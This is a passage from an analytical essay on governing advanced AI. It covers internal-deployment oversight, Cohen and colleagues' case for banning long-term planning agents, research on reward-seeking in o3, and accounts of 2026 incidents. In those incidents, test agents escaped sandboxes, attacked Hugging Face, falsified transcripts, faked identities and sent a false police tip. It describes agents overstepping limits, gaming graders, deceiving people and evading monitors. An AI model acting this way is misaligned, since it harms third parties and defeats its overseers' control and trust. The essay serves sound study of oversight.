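Companies would report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. California and New York already require some confidential reports on internal use. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal from Delaney and colleagues to update a report whenever a change invalidates the published safety case, and to write a longer report after a larger increase in capability or risk.

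A company could still understate the danger, so outsiders need to check. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first such assessment to cover several companies.

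Charnock and colleagues also think companies have little reason to mislead, because a written report could be used against them later. This seems too hopeful, since the report deters a company only if someone eventually discovers the truth.

### Secrecy, security and delay

Companies may object that these reports would give away trade secrets, such as how they use models in training or the fact that a new training run has begun. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public needs only a summary, while regulators and auditors can receive the details in confidence. Companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding model Codex to debug the training of new Codex releases, and Anthropic has published an estimate of how much Mythos Preview raised its staff's productivity.

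Security is a harder problem because a precise description of a monitoring system would help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish between general methods of alignment training, which are mostly safe to publish, and specific safeguards, which companies should share only through secure channels. The distinction is sensible, but each regulator or auditor with a copy is another target for thieves, so security also depends on how well recipients protect the information.

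Researchers may also complain that tests and approvals will hold up useful work, including safety work. Stix and colleagues reply that restrictions would apply only after a model hit a tripwire. Anthropic's assessment took a day, which is a short delay for a model that staff will use for months. However, a quick test is easier to fool. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and so never reach the tripwire.

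### When a model becomes "deployed"

Regulators can attach duties to a product's launch date, but a model in training has no equivalent date. Kwon and Casper explain that companies keep retraining internal systems and connecting them to new tools, and that the line between exempt research and regulated use is often unclear. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely "during the later stages of its development".

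Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed once it is available only within the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes any model that customers can also use, even one that trains the company's next model. They instead define a model as internally deployed when the company uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems.

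Their definition handles the awkward cases better. Oversight should begin when an engineer asks a half-trained model to repair the software that is training it, whether or not the company calls the model finished, but not when the engineer asks it to suggest a restaurant. The definition does not specify how often to repeat the tests, though, and a result from March may no longer describe the model that staff use in May.

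### The same tools, applied earlier

Most of these measures also appear in the case for oversight at the point of use. A developer's office is a point of use, and tests, access limits, monitoring and incident reports work there in much the same way. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues recommend the same limits on context, affordances and permissions for AI research as for power grids. An AI company could copy the careful power company by letting its agent propose changes to training software but not install them, and by testing each change on a small model first.

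However, the limits are harder to keep inside an AI company. The power company could disconnect its agent from the grid and still get useful work from it, but an AI company that keeps its agent away from training software gives up much of the work it wanted the agent to do. Stix and colleagues also expect models to write code faster than engineers can review it. The company might use another model to review the code, but if both models were trained on the same flawed data, the reviewer could share the fault it is supposed to find.

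Even the strictest of these measures, a board's refusal to let staff use a model, would come after the company had trained the model. The weights would still be on the company's servers. Someone could steal them, or a later board could approve their use.

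## The view that some systems cannot be made safe by oversight once built

A board can stop staff from using a finished model, but by then the model exists. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that for one class of systems this is too late, and that governments should not let developers build them. Cohen's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

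The class consists of capable long-term planning agents. In an interview with lead author Michael Cohen, the Center for AI Policy gave the article's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans, which prefers one plan over another when it expects that plan to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores an agent's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is the agent's reward.

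### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from an agent that picks the plan it expects to bring the most reward over a long period. Cohen also requires the agent to be at least as good as people at figuring out how the world works, and to seek more information whenever doing so is worthwhile.

The next premise is that the agent gets its reward through equipment that somebody could tamper with. Suppose a delivery company's software scores a routing agent each day and writes the score to a file. The agent could get a perfect score by planning good routes or by taking control of the file. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, but Cohen sees no reason to expect the same reluctance from an agent whose training rewards only the score.

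The agent also gains if nobody can switch it off. Suppose it can earn one point a day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that the company shuts it down for good. Over 1,000 days of honest work it can expect about 632 points. If it tries to seize control of its scoring, it gets all 1,000 points if it succeeds and none if it fails, so it can expect more points from the attempt than from honest work once its chance of success is above about 63%. The argument is about long-term planners because an agent that counts only the next 10 days can expect about 9.95 points out of 10 from honest work, and would need a chance of success above 99.5% to gain from the attempt.

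These premises imply that a sufficiently capable agent would take control if it had the opportunity. It would then keep using energy and materials to make interruption less likely, because the chance of interruption never falls to zero. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

The last premise is that no test can show that an agent of this kind is safe. An agent that recognises a test gains by behaving well, because the company will deploy it only if it passes. If testers offered the agent a real chance to escape, it might succeed, and if they offered a fake one, it might notice. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press release about the article, calls such testing "either dangerous or uninformative". Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should not build such an agent.

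The argument is about AI systems that may be built in the future. Cohen and colleagues did not think the systems of 2024 were dangerous in this way, and they said it was very hard to predict when later ones might be.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend having simpler AI systems monitor more capable ones as a defence. Cohen expects this to fail if the monitors are reinforcement learners too, because a stronger agent that took control of the reward system could give every monitor the maximum score, which is more than the company could offer. This objection does not apply to a monitor that seeks no reward, such as a fixed rule that blocks all payments above a limit.

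### How much a passed test proves

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how weak a passed test can be. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. A safe system passes 99% of the time, and a dangerous one that recognises tests passes 98% of the time. The chance that a system is dangerous after it passes is

(0.10 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9%.

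The test has hardly changed the estimate. Ten passes in a row would reduce it only to about 9.1%, and that assumes the tests are independent. They would not be, because an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

The result depends almost entirely on how often a dangerous system recognises that it is being tested. The table uses assumed pass rates of 98% for tests the system recognises and 30% for tests it does not.

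| Share of tests that a dangerous system recognises | Its overall pass rate | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.3% | 89% |
| Half | 64% | 6.7% | 80% |
| All | 98% | 9.9% | 18% |

In the bottom row, even a failed test is weak evidence that a system is unsafe, because most of the systems that fail are safe ones that made a mistake. Testers also learn little from a failed test about what to do next. If the company retrains the system and it then passes, the dangerous tendency may be gone, or the system may have become better at passing. The rarity of some failures is a separate problem, which limits what testers can learn even from a system that never recognises a test.

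Researchers could respond by making tests more realistic, so that fewer agents recognise them. Cohen accepts that this will work for a while. But he objects that even hundreds of papers showing that a method works on the best agents of the day would become irrelevant once an agent could tell that it was being tested.

Some evidence suggests that current tests are still informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Cohen's argument. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. OpenAI also warns that a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. For now, the middle row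 of the table is probably a better guide than the bottom one, but nobody can infer the true recognition rate from a model's test scores.

### Whether today's models pursue reward

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the language models of the time were reinforcement learners only in a technical sense. Their strength came from imitating human text, and Cohen considers imitators much safer, because a perfect imitation of a person behaves like a person. Developers have since begun using much more reinforcement learning in training.

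In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for signs of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is normally hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model and an obedient one do the same thing.

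The researchers therefore tested cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership. They took four versions of o3, saved from early to late in a capability training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the first used single quotation marks more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

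Each copy had to learn about two authorities who disagreed. In earlier trials with documents about only one authority, models had inferred that everyone else shared its preference. The team tested three matters of coding style and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws), which took 36 copies of each version. They measured the difference between two opposite copies as

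gap = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it uses the same style when the rival authority prefers it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew from the early versions of the models to the late ones. The gap between two authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

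The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, while the other reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap by the formula above |
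|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a company that tested it only under that condition would have been reassured. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on three models that they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, although the model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader on three tests out of four. The method seems sound, if imperfect. It is less clear how widely the result applies. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an openly documented model. That study was one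 person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

None of this shows that models plan for reward over long periods. The late version of o3 broke a promise to complete one coding task. A model sensitive only to its score on the current task gains little by preventing anyone from switching it off next month. The study therefore supports Cohen's point about tests much better than the point about seizing control.

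An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 also suggests that the behaviour can be confined to certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. It refused as reliably as the normal version when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or someone urged it to escape onto the internet, but it would do these things if the prompt mentioned a grade and a grader was clearly visible. This is reassuring about long-term ambitions but less so about deployment, because much real work involves something that looks like a grade.

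The newest models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. At the higher rate, an agent that faced 25 such scenarios a day would cheat about once a day. The low rates are good news, but a model that had only learned to spot this kind of test would score just as well.

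### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Even if reward-seeking is rare today, more training could spread it. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 practice answers come from reasoning about what the grader will score highly, and these succeed 90% of the time, while the other 80 succeed 60% of the time. If training reinforces answers in proportion to their success, the share that comes from this reasoning rises from 20% to 27% after one round (18 of 66 successes) and to more than 90% after ten. The habit spreads because it tends to occur in successful answers, even though nobody rewards it directly.

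Biologists describe the same process in evolution with the Price equation, in which the average level of a trait rises when the trait correlates with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a simulation with a fixed set of possible answers, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer. The paper also tests the equation on small language models.

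*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to predict how a behaviour will spread during reinforcement learning, based on how common it is beforehand and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the equation's predictions of how much each type of reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual results across 318 runs. The same approach predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different scoring rules. If such forecasts hold up, developers could spot a bad scoring rule before they use it.

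*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research checked it on several training set-ups and models. One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a company has enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts and spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that suits one kind gets practice in only 100 attempts, while attention to the grader can help in all 10,000. In the mathematical model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

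If the hypothesis is right, developers have a problem, because varied training also makes a model useful for many jobs. The hypothesis does not imply that the model will plan for the distant future, since these pressures act on scores for individual practice tasks. But the tasks are getting longer, and a model that practises on projects lasting weeks has more to gain from planning weeks ahead, including from preventing an interruption. The premise about long-term planning is therefore unproven for present models, but I expect it to become more plausible as training tasks lengthen.

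### The argument from computability

Another argument that some systems are uncontrollable comes from the mathematics of computation. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program could guarantee the containment of an AI system far more intelligent than any person.

The proof rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm-checker could always correctly determine whether a program will harm people. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P in a sealed simulation and then does something harmful if P stops. Q would harm people only if P stops, so checking Q for harm would determine whether P stops. This would work for every P, which Turing proved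 impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. It does not rule out proofs about a particular system, or a checker that rejects anything it cannot prove safe, though such a checker would also reject some harmless programs.

Computer users rely on limits of this kind every day. An operating system can protect a file by refusing permission to delete it, even though no program can work out, for every piece of software, whether it will ever try to. A timer that cuts the power after an hour can stop any program, even though nobody can predict, for every program, whether it would stop on its own. The power company that disconnected its agent from the grid did not have to predict what the agent would do.

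Real containment fails for other reasons. "Harm" is much harder to define than "delete this file", and an agent behind a good barrier might find a flaw in it or persuade an engineer to open it. These problems are serious, but the theorem is not evidence about how often they will occur. The case for prohibiting some systems depends on the argument about incentives and tests.

### What the prohibitions would cover

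Cohen and colleagues propose to bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities, without waiting for it to display them. Cohen and colleagues would relax the rules once researchers learn how to verify that such agents are safe.

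In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and call for all countries to stop developing more capable AI. They propose a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring and ban research into more efficient training. They argue that training selects for systems that behave well during training but does not determine what those systems will pursue when they have new options, so almost any superintelligence would have aims incompatible with human survival. This argument does not assume that the system maximises reward. They add that control methods must work on the first system able to overpower people, but researchers can test them only on weaker systems.

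That last point is strong and resembles Cohen's point about tests. The claim about almost any superintelligence is much harder to support. The experiments with o3 and Claude show that training can produce unintended behaviour, but also that the behaviour varies with the model and setting.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes limiting how long an agent may act without human involvement. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, reasons that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions but cannot be sure about a sequence of thousands or millions. In the simplest version of the rule, regulators allow sequences of 100 actions if experience shows that every sequence of up to 99 carries very low risk. They extend the limit again only when there is enough experience at the new length. This rule has an advantage over rules that depend on the state of the world, because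 a regulator can count an agent's actions without knowing everything about its surroundings.

The rule would make it harder for an agent to carry out an escape that needs thousands of uninterrupted steps. But the agent could save its plan in a file and resume after each human check, or pass the work to another agent. Osogami raises a similar problem with limits on computing power, since one run can store results for the next. The step limit also depends on people checking the work properly when the agent reaches it, and it would not catch the power company's small updates, each of which an engineer approves. The rule is useful for restricting long-running tasks, but if Cohen's argument is right, it cannot replace a ban.

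### Objections to a ban

The first difficulty is to define what the law forbids. The *Science* article's definition of a long-term planning agent would cover a program that plans a pension fund's investments, so the law's scope depends almost entirely on the test for "sufficiently capable". The usual proxy for capability is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) times the number of tokens (units of training text). For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the Act's threshold.

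Osogami points out that this measure misses the ability a model gains after training by searching through many possible plans before it acts. Two agents with the same training compute could therefore differ greatly in how well they plan. Cohen replies that regulators should use imperfect proxies and accept forbidding some harmless systems. That is reasonable for a high threshold that affects a few developers, but less so for a low one.

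Verification is harder still, because a developer could train an ordinary language model legally and add the forbidden kind of reinforcement learning later, in private. An inspector would need to see what the computers were doing as well as count them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to nonproliferation also applies, since a ban achieves little if rivals elsewhere can build the same system within months. Supporters answer that the controls must therefore cover chips and, for Yudkowsky and Soares, every country. This answer is consistent, but it makes the policy much more intrusive. Each improvement in training efficiency also lets a developer do more with fewer chips.

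A ban would also give up some benefits. Cohen says that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to identify or build them. Some alternatives would remain legal, such as systems that imitate people. Cohen has also proposed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. It has nothing to gain from changing the outside world, because its actions can have no effect there until the door opens. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for some uses because it could not deal quickly with the rest of the economy.

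Whether a ban is worth the loss of safe systems depends on what share of the systems are dangerous and how the harm from a dangerous one compares with the benefit of a safe one. Nobody knows either number. If 10% of the systems in a class are dangerous and no test can tell which, a ban blocks nine safe systems for each dangerous one. It is worthwhile if the harm from one dangerous system exceeds the benefit of nine safe ones. If 1% are dangerous, the harm would have to exceed the benefit of 99. Permanent loss of control would pass both thresholds, while a mistake that a company can quickly reverse would pass neither. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the risk of catastrophe might be zero, in which case the ban would block useful systems without preventing a catastrophe. Cohen replies that a developer cannot safely find out by building the system.

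## What the escapes of 2026 showed about detection and response

Developers test a model's dangerous abilities before release to learn which safeguards it needs. Between January and July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computers during such tests. These cases are the best evidence so far on how quickly people can notice and stop an agent that has gone beyond its task.

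Most of the cases were escapes, because the agents reached networks their operators meant to keep them off. The main exception is a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had allowed internet access but did not expect agents to use it against real people.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, and in many training runs and tests they were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server that could reach the internet. Many agents shared this server, and they got out of their sandboxes through it.

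The trouble began with ordinary training tasks. On 8 May 2026 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI's technical report lists this note as the first post on what became a message board. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

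Staff had three chances to understand what was happening before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
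- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the server, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a new one, which also wiped the message board.

The July response was fast as a server repair. But OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server came online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or what the contact between agents meant.

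Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the responders had seen it in June. OpenAI's main failure before the attack was therefore in communication rather than detection, since the people who had the information did not get it to those who could have acted on it. This closely fits Manheim and Homewood's point that oversight prevents a failure only when it triggers a control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

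### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that escaped in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

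OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their new message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

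About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because nobody had authorised it. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but enough agents were willing to take part that the attack continued.

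On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents used these credentials to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator control of several groups of machines. By the end of 13 July they had run commands on 41 production servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

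Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July, the day they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. Nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI stopped the tests, cut off the agents' network access and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

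OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July. OpenAI could withdraw the model because no one else had the weights, but it still needed nine days to find every running copy.

If the first visible sign came around 26 May, the warning window lasted about 46 days, until agents took Hugging Face's secrets on 11 July. The stolen credentials were replaceable, but nobody could undo the copying of private data that followed. OpenAI contained the agents on 20 July, a response lag of about 55 days, so it was about nine days late. Its response took about a day if measured only from the alert of 19 July.

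METR also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and it does not know why. It is unclear how much further the attack would have gone without this lucky interruption.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in late July and August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

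OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost every transcript the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, or the company's response and planned fixes. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to confirm the claims in its report. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of why its staff didn't stop them sooner.

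OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the basic scope and terms of the work, and it allowed no more than thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next investigation is not fully independent.

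The amount of material was another problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI kept records that the agents could not alter, but an investigator has to know which records those are.

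Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omits the agents' prompt. Without it, readers cannot judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

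All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that works for several AI developers. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out.

In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. In four runs the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it recognised that the system was real but kept going.

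In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded the target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck.

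The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Without the accident at OpenAI, the incidents might have gone undetected for much longer.

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They included a break-in that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out about seven months earlier, in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

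Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, but people can check very little of it. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, and a minute is far too short for cases like these, in which each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The search therefore depends on Claude's ability to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

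The faulty test environment also affected OpenAI, which reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, again because the fictional target had the same name as the site (OpenAI, 2026). Developers hire outside testers partly for an independent check, but when they hire the same tester, one mistake can affect several companies.

### Anthropic's correction

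In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they reached was part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' written reasoning.

Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

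Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

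Anthropic says it made the earlier claims after a limited analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Early disclosure was useful because the affected companies needed to know what had happened to their systems, but the explanation of the model's motives could have waited.

METR is investigating these incidents too. Its initial agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. As written, these terms are considerably broader than those at OpenAI.

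### The UK institute's test

On 25 July AISI began a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

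In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a sealed environment. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reported that AISI had never seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person.

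AISI found no resulting real-world harm. However, it warned that several cases had come close to causing harm, that avoiding it had depended on people being careful, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was the fastest response in any of the cases, although some of the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. The alert was also partly due to luck. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the traffic looked odd because the agents already had an ordinary internet connection. An agent that used only that connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

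AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not designed its monitoring to watch the test as it ran, and it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

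In August AISI could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. In October AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how alignment failures contributed to the incident. AISI stressed that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. It also said that the causes matter outside testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

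### A false tip to the police

The agents in the incidents at Hugging Face, Irregular and AISI had all been told to hack something. In October Anthropic reported milder cases, at least one of which came from a test with no instruction to hack. In that test, a model that was supposed to interact with randomly chosen websites reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July it submitted a made-up tip, posing as someone who might know about a killing.

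AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the officers who vet such information. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the tip, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Other cases affected websites of the White House and other US government agencies. In some of these cases, models had bypassed fees or access requirements.

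Anthropic said these actions had minimal real-world effects, but it turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### How the cases compare

The detection times in the table run from the first known harmful action to the point when the organisation running the agents noticed it.

| Case | Where it happened | Safeguards reduced or absent | Who noticed | Time to detection | What stopped it | Harm |
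|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
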